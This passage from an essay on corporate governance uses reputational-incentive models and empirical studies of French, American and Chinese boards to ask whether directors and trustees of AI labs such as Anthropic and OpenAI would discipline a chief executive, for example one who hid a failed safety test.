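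D + V(2t − 1) > 0

Her career prospects push her towards toughness if t is above one half and towards friendliness if it is below. But t depends on how the other company's directors vote, and they are making the same calculation about her board. If they expect her board to be tough, a tough reputation becomes more useful to them, so they get tougher, which makes toughness more useful to her. Economists call this strategic complementarity.

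If directors care little about further seats, their own opinions decide the vote and the model has one outcome. If they care enough, it has at least two, and expectations determine which one occurs. In Levit and Malenko's illustration, each board has nine directors, five votes pass the proposal, and the average director slightly prefers to leave power with the chief executive. When directors don't care about further seats, the proposal passes about 40% of the time. When a further seat is worth 5 in the model's units, it passes about 35% of the time, because every director now leans slightly more toward the side most already favored. When a seat is worth 50, the same distribution of private opinions allows one stable outcome in which about 98% of directors vote for the proposal and another in which about 5% do.

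Similar countries or industries could therefore have very different standards of oversight, which researchers can test by comparing countries. It also follows that the private opinions of a community's members aren't enough to show whether it punishes discipline. Most members may think a chief executive deserves to go, but a director who removed him could still suffer for it if each person handing out posts expects the others to prefer someone more accommodating.

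### The share of posts that matters

A simplified version applies to overseers whose next job may be a fellowship, a professorship or a government appointment instead of another board seat. Suppose a director's reputation can bring her future posts worth V = 10, and the time, stress and legal risk of acting against the chief executive amount to c = 2. People who welcome discipline control a share g of the posts. She is a candidate for their posts if she acts and for everyone else's if she stays quiet. Acting therefore changes her prospects by 10g − 10(1 − g), or V(2g − 1), and she acts if that is more than 2. This is Levit and Malenko's rule with g in place of t and −2 in place of D.

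| Share of posts, g | 2g − 1 | Change in prospects | Net of the cost of acting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.4 | −4 | −6 | Stays quiet |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −2 | Stays quiet |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | +2 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 0.8 | +0.6 | +6 | +4 | Acts |

So g has to exceed 0.6. A bare majority of sympathetic appointers isn't enough, because she has to recover the cost of acting too.

The quantity 2g − 1 runs from −1 to +1 and is equivalent to the score s in the earlier measure of how a community would judge a director. The two safety researchers in the thought experiment about who funds the field had scores of −0.4 and +0.6, which correspond to g = 0.3 and g = 0.8. V is how much the director depends on other people's judgement. Doubling V to 20 changes the −6 to −10 when g is 0.3 and the +4 to +10 when g is 0.8, so greater dependence makes her more timid in the first case and bolder in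 the second.

The value of g can also change. Suppose that 30% of posts belong to people who always welcome discipline, 10% to people who never do, and 60% to people who follow custom. The more directors act, the more people in this last group see acting as part of the job. If a is the share of directors whom everyone expects to act, then g = 0.3 + 0.6a, and g passes 0.6 when a passes one half. If people expect 40% of directors to act, g is 0.54, acting isn't worthwhile, nobody acts, and g falls to 0.3. If they expect 60%, g is 0.66, everybody acts, and g rises to 0.9.

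Near the tipping point, small reforms can have large effects. With expectations stuck at 40%, cutting the cost of acting from 2 to 0.5, perhaps by paying directors' legal bills, lowers the required g to 0.525. Directors then gain by acting, and they move to the outcome in which everybody acts. The change would be less abrupt among real directors, whose opinions differ, but Levit and Malenko find the same amplification in their full model.

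I think the feedback is probably weaker for lab overseers than for company directors. In Levit and Malenko's model, a board that votes for shareholder control changes who does the hiring at that company. But a trustee who disciplines a lab's chief executive doesn't change who runs the universities and foundations that might employ her next, though she can change custom. Levit and Malenko also find that one board's effects on another fade as the number of companies grows, and are strongest where a few companies draw on the same pool of directors. Anthropic and OpenAI draw partly on the same pool, so what happens to members of one lab's oversight body is likely to shape what members of the other's expect.

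### Transparency, board size and extra seats

Measures that make directors care more about their reputations strengthen whichever tendency already exists, whether to discipline leadership or to defer to it. Levit and Malenko derive this result for several common reforms.

Publishing individual votes ties directors' reputations more closely to how they voted. This makes directors tougher if the people who appoint them like toughness, but if those people like friendliness, a director who might have opposed the chief executive in private reconsiders. In *The Labor Market for Directors, Reputational Concerns, and Externalities*, a summary for general readers, Levit and Malenko gave the example of a 2004 US rule that makes companies disclose when a director leaves over a disagreement. The rule was meant to expose trouble, but if chief executives control most appointments, it may have discouraged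 directors from opposing them. Directors on the same board also compete for the same outside posts, so with open voting each can gain by standing out from the others.

A larger board has a similar effect if a simple majority decides, directors care enough about further seats, and each director's chance of leaving stays the same. Its votes are easier to predict, so directors elsewhere can be more confident about which reputation will be useful. If each director has a 60% chance of voting for a proposal, it passes 65% of the time on a board of three and 73% of the time on a board of nine. If each has a 40% chance, it passes 35% and 27% of the time.

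Letting people sit on more boards raises the value of a reputation, so a cap on seats should help where a reputation for friendliness to management wins directors more seats, and do harm where a reputation for toughness does. In 2012, 74% of S&P 500 companies had such a cap, up from 27% in 2006. The usual reason for a cap is that busy directors don't have enough time, which Levit and Malenko leave out of their model.

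They also show that more toughness isn't always better. In an extension of the model, some companies do best when the chief executive keeps control, but directors who want to look tough still take it away. By analogy, an overseer in a community that admires confrontation might dismiss a chief executive who deserved to stay. Appointers also learn less from a tough vote when nearly every director casts one. If 98% of directors vote the same way, the vote hardly helps appointers find those who would have done so on principle.

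### Two audiences that want opposite things

Directors often answer to more than one community. In *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (2013, final version 2014), Bar-Isaac and Deb studied a person whose two audiences have opposing preferences. Their main example is a middle manager who reports to a finance director and a marketing director. The example carries over fairly easily to a trustee with standing among both AI safety researchers and technology investors.

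Suppose that in every period the trustee does two things that bear on the lab, such as voting in a closed meeting and giving a public speech. In each, she can be tough, be lenient or compromise between the two. Researchers prefer tough conduct and investors prefer lenient conduct. The trustee is naturally either tough or lenient, and neither audience knows which. She loses nothing by following her nature, 0.3 by compromising and 0.5 by acting against her nature. Each audience rewards her for the conduct it expects from her in both settings, with 1 for each action it likes best, 0.8 for each compromise and nothing for the opposite. She values next period's rewards at 90% of this period's. These numbers are made up, but the conditions and payoffs below come from Bar-Isaac and Deb's formulas.

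If both audiences can see everything, she can compromise in both settings indefinitely. She gets 1.6 from each audience and loses 0.6 in total from the two compromises, which leaves 2.6 per period. She doesn't deviate, because one openly tough or lenient act would show both audiences what she is, and she would then please only one of them and get 2 per period.

Now suppose that researchers see only the speech and investors hear only about the vote. Compromise then breaks down, because a naturally tough trustee could follow her nature and delight the researchers with a wholeheartedly tough speech, and the investors would never know. A half-hearted speech would therefore show that the speaker was naturally lenient, so nobody gives one. With these numbers, the trustee is tough in public and lenient in the meeting, whatever her nature. Each audience foresees this, so she gets 1 from each, but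 acting against her nature in one setting reduces her total to 1.5. If nobody were forming an opinion of her, she would follow her nature in both settings and get 2.

Boardrooms are private, so each audience tends to see only part of a lab overseer's conduct. Company leaders and investors are more likely to hear how a trustee behaved in a meeting, while researchers mostly see what she writes and says in public. Her public record of concern about AI risk is therefore weak evidence of how she votes.

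If the audiences can't be made to see the same things, Bar-Isaac and Deb suggest openly giving up one of them. A naturally tough trustee who renounced all future work with technology investors would get 2 instead of 1.5. Her reputational concentration would rise, but everyone would know whose judgement she cared about.

This result is compatible with Levit and Malenko's warning about transparency because the effect of publishing a director's votes depends on her audience. If nearly everyone who matters to her career wants the chief executive left alone, publishing her votes makes her more timid. If her reputation depends on communities that want opposite things, publishing them may let her hold a middle position that both can accept. But a position that suits a trustee is not always good oversight, and compromise would be a poor response to a chief executive who had hidden a failed safety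 test. The compromise also requires a long time horizon. With only two periods, it fails even when both audiences see everything, because nobody has a reason to compromise in the last period. A trustee who expects to leave soon faces much the same situation.

### Why directors who agree may still stay silent

Everything so far concerns one director's incentives, but removing a chief executive takes several votes. Warther (1998), in *Board effectiveness and board dissent*, modelled a board of two in which the chief executive can remove a director who opposes him. Directors become reluctant to oppose him and often vote unanimously for management, so outsiders learn little from a unanimous vote of confidence.

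Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu (2012), in *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover*, published in revised form in 2018, extended the idea to boards of any size. In their model, each director has some private evidence about whether the chief executive is any good, and each loses something if the company ends up with a bad one. A director who votes to dismiss him is penalized only if the vote fails. He may not renominate her, or other boards may come to see her as a "troublemaker".

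On a hypothetical board of three, two votes are enough to replace the chief executive. Director A has concluded that he should go. She values replacing him at 3 and being on the losing side at −6, and she doesn't know how B and C will vote.

1. If both of them vote to dismiss him, he goes whatever A does, so her vote changes nothing and costs nothing.
2. If exactly one of them does, A's vote decides the matter, and voting for dismissal gains her 3.
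3. If neither does, the motion fails by two votes to one, and voting for dismissal costs her 6.

| Chance that each colleague votes to dismiss | A's vote decides | A votes alone | Expected gain from voting to dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 64% | −2.88 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| 80% | 32% | 4% | +0.72 |

A director votes for dismissal only if she thinks each colleague's chance of doing the same exceeds L/(L + 2G), where G is her gain from a successful dismissal and L is her loss from a failed one. This threshold is 50% when her loss is twice her gain.

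B and C may be in the same position. If all three privately want him gone but each sees a 40% chance that the others will vote to remove him, all three vote to keep him, and each leaves the meeting believing that the others support him. If each puts the chance at 60%, they remove him unanimously and nobody is penalized.

Directors could try to solve this by talking before the vote, but the chief executive might learn who spoke against him. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu include both the discussion and that risk in their model. Suppose the chief executive, and any replacement, is equally likely to be good or bad. If a director's evidence is right 70% of the time, their formula implies that directors on a board of three will speak honestly only if the expected penalty for speaking is less than about 75% of the loss from having a bad chief executive. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, the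 limit drops to about 32%. Above the limit, they all praise the chief executive and vote to keep him. Better evidence helps because it makes a director surer of her own view and surer that the others have seen something similar.

Bad public news helps directors act on their doubts, because each knows that the others have seen it. A director with private concerns may stay silent when the public news is good, because she expects it to reassure her colleagues. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu use this to explain why boards often wait until the damage is obvious, when a dismissal is safe to propose but much of the harm has happened. This is a problem for AI labs, where sales and benchmark scores are public but worrying internal test results may not be.

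Reputational dependence makes the problem worse in two ways if the director's community admires the chief executive. It raises the penalty for losing. If the whole board depends on that community, each director also knows that the others fear the same penalty, and so expects less support from them. At Anthropic, a contested dismissal could need the votes of all four of the trust's directors. With the same gain of 3 and loss of 6, each would need to be about 87% confident that each of the other three would vote for dismissal. On the three-person board, A could not lose if one colleague was certain to vote for dismissal.

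The assumption that directors lose standing only when they try to remove a chief executive and fail is doubtful. *Sacking a CEO can ‘harm a board director’s career’* (Hinks, 2025) reports research in which directors who forced out underperforming chief executives also lost standing. If so, being sure of the votes would not remove a director's fear of the penalty. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu take the penalty as given. Levit and Malenko's model partly explains it, since the size of the penalty depends on who controls the posts the director wants next.

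### Directors who would act anyway

Many directors would object to this. Some think removing a dangerous chief executive is simply right, some take their legal duties seriously, and some are near the end of their careers and no longer want anything from anyone.

In Levit and Malenko's model, D can be large, and some directors always have convictions that outweigh any career concern. In the simplified version, suppose the director's conscience makes acting worth 5 to her before the cost of 2, so that D is +3 instead of −2. She then acts as long as people who approve control more than 35% of posts, a lower threshold than before. If D is above 10, she acts even if nobody with a post to offer approves.

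If a director does not care about further posts, V is zero. She neither fears punishment nor hopes for reward, so her decision depends only on D. A wealthy retired director will act if she has a strong sense of duty, but not if she finds confrontation unpleasant and has no particular view. Fama and Jensen's outside directors were diligent because they had careers to protect, so an overseer without that incentive is a safe choice only if something else motivates her.

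Legal duty is a weak threat, since courts seldom second-guess honest directors, but it may work as an excuse. A director who can tell her friends that the law left her no choice will probably lose less of their respect than one who seems to have chosen to oppose leadership. OpenAI's commitment to Delaware about safety decisions could give directors that excuse, even if no one ever enforces it.

Models that leave conscience out, or treat it as a fixed private trait, predict too much silence. They also understate the value of a few principled people, because one colleague whose vote is certain can make it safe for others to follow. But Levit and Malenko draw each director's opinion independently, so their model misses convictions that a whole board has picked up from the same community. If those include a belief that the chief executive is indispensable, directors who follow their conscience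 will protect him.

I think the largest omission from these models is persuasion. In them, a community judges a director by what kind of person her vote shows her to be, and she cannot change its members' opinion of the chief executive. A real director can publish her reasons. If they are good and she is free to disclose the evidence, people who would have punished her for an unexplained dismissal may decide that she was right. They may even be more inclined to believe her if the vote plainly damaged her own prospects.

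## Evidence on boards that share a network with the chief executive

Boards seldom dismiss a chief executive, and when they do, outsiders rarely learn how each director voted. Researchers therefore study how often companies replace their chief executives after poor results. Replacement is usually more common when profits or share prices fall, and economists call the strength of that link turnover-performance sensitivity. If directors are more lenient towards members of their own network, the link should be weaker where the board and the chief executive share a network.

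Researchers have found this pattern in France and the United States, for ties ranging from a shared career to a shared home region. The French studies are the most relevant to the concern about AI lab boards, because they cover a small elite whose members keep working alongside one another for decades.

### Former officials in French boardrooms

Two small schools have supplied much of the leadership of French business. École Polytechnique trains engineers, and the École Nationale d'Administration (ENA) trained senior officials. Together they took in about 500 students a year. Around 50 of the best joined one of five prestigious branches of the civil service, often went on to advise a minister, and then moved into the top management of a large company. In *Social Networks in The Boardroom*, Kramarz and Thesmar (2006) found that former civil servants headed 12% of the companies listed in Paris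 between 1994 and 2001, but those companies held 65% of the assets.

They then used company yearbooks, *Who's Who* and alumni directories to trace the backgrounds of directors and chief executives from 1992 to 2003. They compared ENA graduates, Polytechnique graduates who had worked as state engineers, and Polytechnique graduates who had gone straight into business.

Chief executives who had been officials tended to have other former officials on their boards. ENA graduates filled 16% of board seats under an ENA chief executive and 5% under a chief executive from none of the three groups. With about 600 listed companies, the average chance that a given director sat on a given board was about 0.2%. That chance rose by 0.5 to 1 percentage point if the director and the chief executive belonged to the same network of former officials. Polytechnique graduates who had gone straight into business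 showed no such preference for one another, although they had attended the same school as the state engineers.

Kramarz and Thesmar also looked at what happened to chief executives whose returns fell behind the rest of their industry. They counted a company as connected if its chief executive and at least two of its directors were former officials from either school. The table shows the odds that a company changed its chief executive in the following year, calculated from their coefficients for a company with a single board, no large shareholder and no history of state ownership. The odds at an unconnected company with average returns are set to 1.

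| Return on assets compared with the industry | Unconnected company | Connected company |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 points below | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 points below | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 12 points below | 3.2 | 1.6 |

At unconnected companies, the odds that the chief executive would leave more than tripled as returns fell from average to 12 points below, while at connected companies they hardly changed. With ordinary results, connected chief executives left more often than others, perhaps for better jobs, though this difference is only weakly significant. Their connections began to protect them when returns were about five points below the industry's, a level at which a board should be considering whether to replace them.

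These estimates are rough, since the standard error on the central coefficient is half its size. Kramarz and Thesmar also couldn't tell dismissals from voluntary departures, though they left out chief executives aged 65 and over to exclude most retirements. They still found the weaker link between poor results and replacement in the version they published later, *Social networks in the boardroom* (Kramarz and Thesmar, 2013). They also reported there that connected companies paid their chief executives more and made acquisitions that created less value.

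Bang Dang Nguyen, a finance researcher at Cambridge, found a similar result using his own measure of ties. He coded the schools and careers of directors at the largest French listed companies from 1994 to 2001, which gave him 2,536 half-yearly observations. He reported in *It's not what you know, it's who you know* (2012), a Cambridge Judge Business School feature on his research, that boards were almost three times less likely to fire a connected chief executive than an unconnected one with the same poor performance.

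In *Does the Rolodex Matter?*, Nguyen (2012) also followed French chief executives who lost their jobs. Only 62% found new employment, but connected ones were more likely to find a new job and a better one. Fama had expected the job market to punish managers who did badly, and Nguyen called the French outcome "a huge failure" of that theory. The pattern may not be limited to France. IEDP's *Corporate Governance and the Old Boys' Network*, a summary of the research for managers, describes how Sir Patrick Meaney lost his company in 1983 to what was then the largest hostile takeover in British history. Within weeks he was chairman of the Rank Organisation, and the rumour among his former staff was that he owed the post to his rugby club.

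A director who votes to remove a chief executive from the same network will probably meet him again, in a post where he can retaliate, and so has reason to be cautious. The connection could also make the vote easier, since a director who expects a friend to find another good job has less to feel guilty about. The lower rate of dismissal suggests that caution usually had the stronger effect.

#### Why the directors held back

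None of these studies observed the directors' motives. Kramarz and Thesmar draw on sociologists who found that members of the French elite trade favours with individual outsiders but try to build a good name with everybody in their own subgroup. Kramarz and Thesmar also thought that a well-connected chief executive might retaliate against a hostile director even after losing his job. Nguyen's hypothesis, as IEDP summarises it, was that directors go easy on their peers because they fear reprisals or a loss of reputation in the network, which is very close to reputational dependence.

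Patronage would produce the same figures, though, because directors would be grateful to the chief executive for their seats. Kramarz and Thesmar quote Claude Bébéar, a former head of the insurer AXA, who thought French directors were reluctant to fire the person at the top because "They owe him their seats".

Kramarz and Thesmar found no significant protection among Polytechnique graduates who had gone straight into business. This seems to favour the reputational explanation, because these graduates shared a school with the chief executive but not a small career ladder. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for former officials, and state engineers alone showed no significant protection either. The effect for former officials comes mostly from ENA graduates, so it is hard to know which feature of their network mattered.

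Pascal Nguyen and Cédric Van Appelghem, in *X, ENA... The power of the network, an obstacle to executive control*, use the media group Vivendi as an example of such a network's influence. Vivendi lost €23.3 billion in 2002. Its chief executive, Jean-Marie Messier, had attended Polytechnique (known as X) and ENA and then worked as a state finance inspector. His board included three Polytechnique graduates and four ENA graduates who had also been finance inspectors. Nguyen and Van Appelghem think the directors' indulgence let the trouble grow. That is plausible, but by their count about a third of the chief executives in France's main share index came from these two schools, so any list of French corporate disasters would include boards like this one even if the network did no harm. The network also did not protect Messier indefinitely, since he was out of the job by the middle of 2002.

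### Ties on American boards

American business has no equivalent of ENA, so researchers there have used looser measures. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, studied the largest US companies (the Fortune 100) from 1996 to 2005. They checked whether directors and chief executives shared a university, military service, home region, academic discipline or industry. By the conventional test of independence, 87% of boards had an independent majority. The figure fell to 62% when they no longer counted socially linked directors as independent.

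In 2000 the healthcare company Cardinal Health had thirteen directors, ten of whom passed the conventional test of independence. One of the ten came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university, and had given the chief executive's son a job at his firm. Another had studied the same subject as the chief executive at the same university, and three more had other informal ties. That left five of the thirteen directors independent in both senses.

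Boards with a majority of directors who were socially as well as conventionally independent paid their chief executives $3.3 million a year less, against average pay of $12.8 million. A conventionally independent majority made no significant difference. Chief executive turnover was also more closely tied to performance on the socially independent boards. Boards with social links apparently found it hard even to refuse a chief executive, though Strine, the judge in the Oracle case, thought refusing a colleague something was easier than accusing him of wrongdoing. The measure of social links is crude and may capture similarity more than friendship, because two people can share a home region and an academic subject without having met.

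In *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, Fracassi and Tate (2012) counted a director as tied to the chief executive if the two could have known each other through another company's board, a past employer, the same school at the same time, or a club or charity in which both were active. Their sample covered 2,083 American companies between 2000 and 2007. On average, about 15% of a company's directors had such a tie, but at Citigroup in 2001 the figure was 56%.

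Fracassi and Tate judged boards partly by their companies' acquisitions, which the chief executive often proposes and the board has to approve. Companies whose directors had more ties to the chief executive bid for other companies more often. Their average bid cost their own shareholders $473 million, $354 million more than the average bid by other companies. In one respect, acquisitions are a closer comparison for a lab than dismissals, because a board that turns down an acquisition is refusing a project the chief executive wants, much as a board does when it blocks a release.

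After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, American lawmakers and stock exchanges demanded more independent directors. Boards complied, but Fracassi and Tate found no significant change in the share of directors with ties to the chief executive.

#### Co-option and politics

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office, without considering personal history. As that share rose, the chief executive's dismissal depended less on performance, and the chief executive's pay and the company's investment increased. Independent directors who joined after the chief executive behaved as though they weren't independent. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive took office predicted a board's toughness better than the usual count of independent directors.

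At a company whose founder has always been chief executive, every later director counts as co-opted, including those whom Anthropic's trust elects.

Lee, Lee and Nagarajan (2014), in *Birds of a Feather*, used political donations to work out whether independent directors and chief executives leaned towards the same party at about 2,700 American companies between 1996 and 2009. Boards that shared their chief executive's politics were less likely to dismiss one who performed badly, and their companies had lower valuations and were more likely to commit accounting fraud.

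Among the ties researchers have measured, political alignment is the closest to shared belief, because directors can share a chief executive's politics without knowing him or hoping to gain anything from his friends.

### Separating the tie from what comes with it

Chief executives influence who joins their boards, so a board full of the chief executive's acquaintances may result from power he already had. Two studies support this. Hwang and Kim found that socially linked directors accumulate over a chief executive's tenure. In Fracassi and Tate's data, new directors had more ties to the chief executive at companies whose rules made management harder to remove. A one-standard-deviation increase in their measure of this entrenchment was associated with an 18% rise in new directors' ties.

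Kramarz and Thesmar tried to account for the possibility that some people are in demand as directors everywhere and that some companies attract particular kinds of people. The chief executive's network still predicted who joined the board, even after they controlled for who had been on it the year before. Sitting directors also brought in people like themselves. Kramarz and Thesmar could not rule out that some companies prefer ENA graduates in every senior role, because an ENA chief executive's successor was usually also an ENA graduate.

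Fracassi and Tate studied independent directors who died or who left at or after their company's mandatory retirement age, since these departures shouldn't depend much on how the company is doing.

1. They found 967 such departures. In 151 of them, the director had a tie to the chief executive.
2. They compared each company's market value, relative to the book value of its assets, in the two years before and after.
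3. After a director with a tie left, value rose by about 11%. After a director without one left, it rose by about 3%.
4. The gap of about 7% is their estimate of what the tie had been costing, because any effect of simply losing an older director should appear in both groups.

Most of this gain came at companies where shareholders had weak rights, which suggests that a friendly board does less harm when someone else can discipline the chief executive. Outside shareholders can't vote out the oversight bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI, so these labs are more like the companies with weak rights. But the difference between companies with weak and strong shareholder rights wasn't statistically significant, and the 7% gap is significant only at the 10% level.

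The design also relies heavily on retirements, since only 17 of the directors with ties died. A director can stay on past retirement age until a bad period is over, and the company's value would then rise after the departure even if the tie had done no harm. Fracassi and Tate found no sign of this among directors without ties, and their results were similar when they looked at deaths alone, though 17 deaths is a small sample.

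Directors who know a chief executive well may keep him after a bad year because they know it wasn't his fault, which would be good judgement. But Nguyen found that connected chief executives kept their jobs more often even after he accounted for their ability and for what connected boards might know. Closely connected companies were also more likely to underperform than to outperform, so the boards' patience didn't seem to help. Hwang and Kim found that the extra pay that socially linked boards gave chief executives went with weaker operating results afterwards, which makes it hard to explain as fair pay for a harder job.

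Even if ties do make directors more lenient, the reason may not be fear for their own standing. *Protecting Your Friends* found that division managers with a school, work or social tie to the chief executive were about 40% less likely to leave in a way that looked involuntary. Their divisions' performance had no clear link to whether they left, though it mattered a lot for managers without a tie. Here the chief executive has the power to dismiss and usually has little to fear from a subordinate, so friendship, loyalty or better information probably explains most of the difference in departures. These could also explain much of the leniency on boards.

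### What a chief executive tells a friendly board

Some researchers think that ties to the chief executive can make a board better at its job. In *Collaboration in the Boardroom*, Westphal (1999) surveyed 243 chief executives and 564 outside directors. Directors who were friends with the chief executive gave more advice and didn't appear to monitor any less. The finding about advice is more convincing than the one about monitoring, because directors may not admit in a survey to going easy on a friend.

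*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) explains why friendship between a board and its chief executive might help. A board needs information both to advise a chief executive and to overrule him, and most of that information comes from him. Suppose the chief executive gains 2 from good advice on a plan and loses 5 if the board overrules it.

- If he thinks an informed board would overrule him 60% of the time, telling the directors everything costs him 3 on average. That is more than the advice is worth, so he keeps quiet.
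- If he thinks the chance is 20%, telling them costs him 1, so he talks.

With these made-up numbers, the chief executive will confide in any board that he thinks would overrule him less than 40% of the time. A very tough board may therefore know too little to check him. A board that would overrule him 39% of the time is more useful than one that never would, since it hears just as much.

Schmidt (2009), in *Costs and benefits of "friendly" boards during mergers and acquisitions*, studied 7,154 takeovers announced between 1994 and 2006. He looked for ties between directors and the chief executive through clubs, charities, university boards and business schools. He scored companies as needing more monitoring if they had spare cash, an entrenched chief executive and few outside monitors, and as needing more advice if they had a complex business, an inexperienced chief executive and knowledgeable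 directors.

He measured success by how far the buyer's share price moved, beyond what would normally be expected, when it announced the deal. The average was 0.15% for buyers whose boards had ties to the chief executive and 0.81% for the rest. This small difference combined two large, opposite effects. Ties lowered the return by 1.38 percentage points at companies with an above-average need for monitoring and raised it by 1.91 points at companies with an above-average need for advice.

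Ties between the chief executive and the board were also more common in deals with very large losses or gains. Schmidt found such ties in 64% of a set of notorious deals that each cost the buyer's shareholders more than $1 billion, and in 58% of deals that gained shareholders more than $1 billion, compared with 31% of all deals in the same period. The pattern remained when Schmidt allowed for other differences between companies, which matters because large companies probably have both better-connected directors and larger gains and losses.

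An AI lab is a complicated business overseen by part-timers, so advice matters there too. But deciding whether to discipline the chief executive is monitoring almost by definition, and that is where Schmidt found that ties did harm. Adams and Ferreira's argument still bears on whether directors find out that something is wrong, most strongly where the chief executive is their only source. A committee that can question staff directly doesn't need the chief executive to like it to be informed, and a chief executive who has hidden a failed safety test is unlikely to want advice about it. A friendly board can also act only rarely on what the chief executive tells it, because once he has seen it do so, he will tell it less.

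### Directors with no tie to the chief executive

These researchers all compared directors by their link to the chief executive, but a director can be reputationally dependent without one. A young researcher who fears for her next fellowship but has never met the chief executive would usually count as unconnected in Fracassi and Tate's data. If directors like her are lenient, their presence in the comparison group would make the measured effect of ties understate how much networks protect chief executives.

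The French networks are more relevant, because a director could belong to one without having met the chief executive. But Kramarz and Thesmar tested only boards that shared a network with their chief executive, so they didn't examine how a board full of ENA graduates treated an outsider. The sociologists they cite found that members of the French elite were more likely to take hostile action against other subgroups than against their own, so such a board might well have been tougher than average. Nguyen advised shareholders not to let a board be "dominated by one social network". His data support this advice where the chief executive belongs to that network, but give no reason to expect leniency where the chief executive is an outsider.

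Most of these researchers also judged boards by profits, share prices and pay, which outsiders can see. Investors may therefore press directors to remove a failing chief executive. An AI lab's directors would face less pressure over a failed safety test that stayed hidden while sales were good. But a trustee who joined to prevent a catastrophe may care much more about a hidden safety failure than an ordinary director does about a bad year. The French estimates could therefore be too low or too high for AI labs.

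A direct test would take directors with no tie to the chief executive and compare the votes of those who depended on people who admired him with the votes of those who depended on people who didn't. Most companies keep individual directors' votes private, but some directors have put their objections on record, and researchers have followed their later careers.

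## Evidence on what happens to directors who dissent

The best records of directors' objections come from China. Since 2004, its securities regulator has required listed companies to disclose every vote an independent director casts against a proposal, along with the director's name, the subject and the stated opinion.

China modelled its independent directors on American practice. They must make up at least a third of a listed company's board and can serve at most two three-year terms at any one company, so a director in a second term has no reappointment to protect. According to a 2004 survey by the Shanghai Stock Exchange, chairmen put 88% of proposals on the agenda, and managers or large shareholders put up the rest. The same people usually nominate the independent directors, so a director who votes no is nearly always opposing whoever nominated them.

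### Who objects

Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected these votes by hand for 2004 to 2012. They counted abstentions as dissent because a proposal needs a majority of votes in favour and regulators treat the two alike. They found dissent on 859 proposals, at about 0.6% of all board meetings. Only 5.9% of independent directors dissented at all in those nine years, usually alone. Dissent is also rare in Israel, where researchers who read board minutes found that directors disagreed with the chief executive at about 2% of meetings.

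Jiang and colleagues compared independent directors who voted on the same proposal, using the 721 cases in which they split. Comparing dissenters with directors in general would be misleading, because a company with combative directors may never bring them a dubious proposal. In the split votes, a director's average chance of dissenting was 34%.

| Compared with a colleague voting on the same proposal | Change in the chance of dissenting |
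|---|---|
| Ten years older | About 3 points lower |
| In a first term instead of a second | About 5 points lower |
| More press coverage (by one standard deviation) | About 4 points higher |
| More board seats (by one standard deviation) | 2.5 to 4.1 points higher |

Lawyers were the most likely to dissent and the heads of other companies the least. Directors with a social tie to the chairman, chief executive or owner dissented less, which fits the evidence on connected boards in France and the United States.

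Older directors were less likely to dissent, but only if they had a reputation to protect. About 15% of the directors had recently appeared in a leading newspaper, and for them being ten years older roughly halved the chance of dissent. Age made almost no difference among directors with no other board seat.

These results support Fama and Jensen's view that directors with careers ahead of them make better monitors. Similarly, in the United States, Masulis, Wang and colleagues found in *Directors Older and Wiser or Too Old to Govern* that older independent directors attended fewer meetings and were less likely to serve on important committees. An AI lab that recruits eminent retired people because they have no further career ambitions may find that some of them do less work.

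But the Chinese directors had an unusually sympathetic audience. Only 14% of the directors were executives of other companies, compared with about half of independent directors in the United States. Most of the rest were academics, former officials or other professionals. The regulator also supported dissenters, since a dissenting vote almost always led to an investigation of the company. Levit and Malenko's model predicts that directors who depend on other people's judgement will be bolder in these conditions, so the Chinese results are weak evidence of how directors behave when their community admires the chief executive.

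### What a vote against management costs

Jiang and colleagues also followed what happened to the dissenters' board seats.

- 10.7% of dissenters left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of colleagues who had not dissented.
- 44.6% of dissenters were reappointed, compared with 55.6% of the others.
- Dissenters gained 0.15 more seats at other companies over the next three years than silent colleagues on the same board.

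A director who dissents in a first term loses, on average, about a tenth of a board seat through a lower chance of reappointment and gains slightly more than that on other boards. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of zero.

Dissent was a gamble mainly for directors who were not well known, which the average doesn't show. They accounted for nearly all of the gains in seats at other companies, probably because appointers learn more from a dissenting vote when they have never heard of the director. Younger and less prominent directors also had the clearest increase in the risk of losing their current seat. Better-known directors neither gained nor lost much, yet they dissented more often, so the hope of further seats can't be their main reason for dissenting.

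Dissenting directors may have been protecting themselves from scandal. Jiang and colleagues found that when the authorities punished a company for wrongdoing, 44% of its independent directors were penalized too. Having dissented lowered that risk to about 31%, though the estimate is only weakly significant. Regulators also tended to treat a whole board more leniently if any member had objected, so directors could benefit from a colleague's dissent without voting no themselves.

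#### A less hopeful result

Du, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, reached a gloomier conclusion from the opinions that Chinese independent directors must also publish on matters such as loans to shareholders and the appointment of executives. Between 2005 and 2010, only 138 of the 10,142 opinions in the sample expressed reservations or objections.

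Investors seemed to value these objections. The company's own shares fell by about 1% over three days, as expected after bad news. But shares in other companies where the objecting directors held board seats did about 1.5 percentage points better than shares in companies linked to directors who had not objected, after adjusting for other differences.

The people who filled board seats responded less favorably to objections. Directors who had objected held 1.59 seats on average in the year of the objection and 1.02 two years later. Much of this fall was unrelated to the objection, since other directors also lost seats to term limits and retirement. After adjusting for such factors, Du and colleagues found that objectors lost about an eighth of a seat more than other directors. Objectors were also less likely to keep their seat at the company they had criticized (46% did, compared with 58%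 of other directors).

Du and colleagues think the explanation is that controlling shareholders decide who sits on Chinese boards and prefer lenient directors. They scored companies from 0 to 4 on how entrenched the controlling shareholder was, with points for features such as a very large main shareholder or one person serving as both chairman and chief executive. Objectors were more likely than other directors to keep their seats at other companies that scored low. They estimate that this advantage disappears at a score of about 2, and that objectors do worse than other directors at 3 or 4.

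This fits Levit and Malenko's model, but the pattern is only weakly significant. It disappeared when Du and colleagues used a statistical method meant to correct for differences between directors who object and those who don't.

#### Why the two studies disagree

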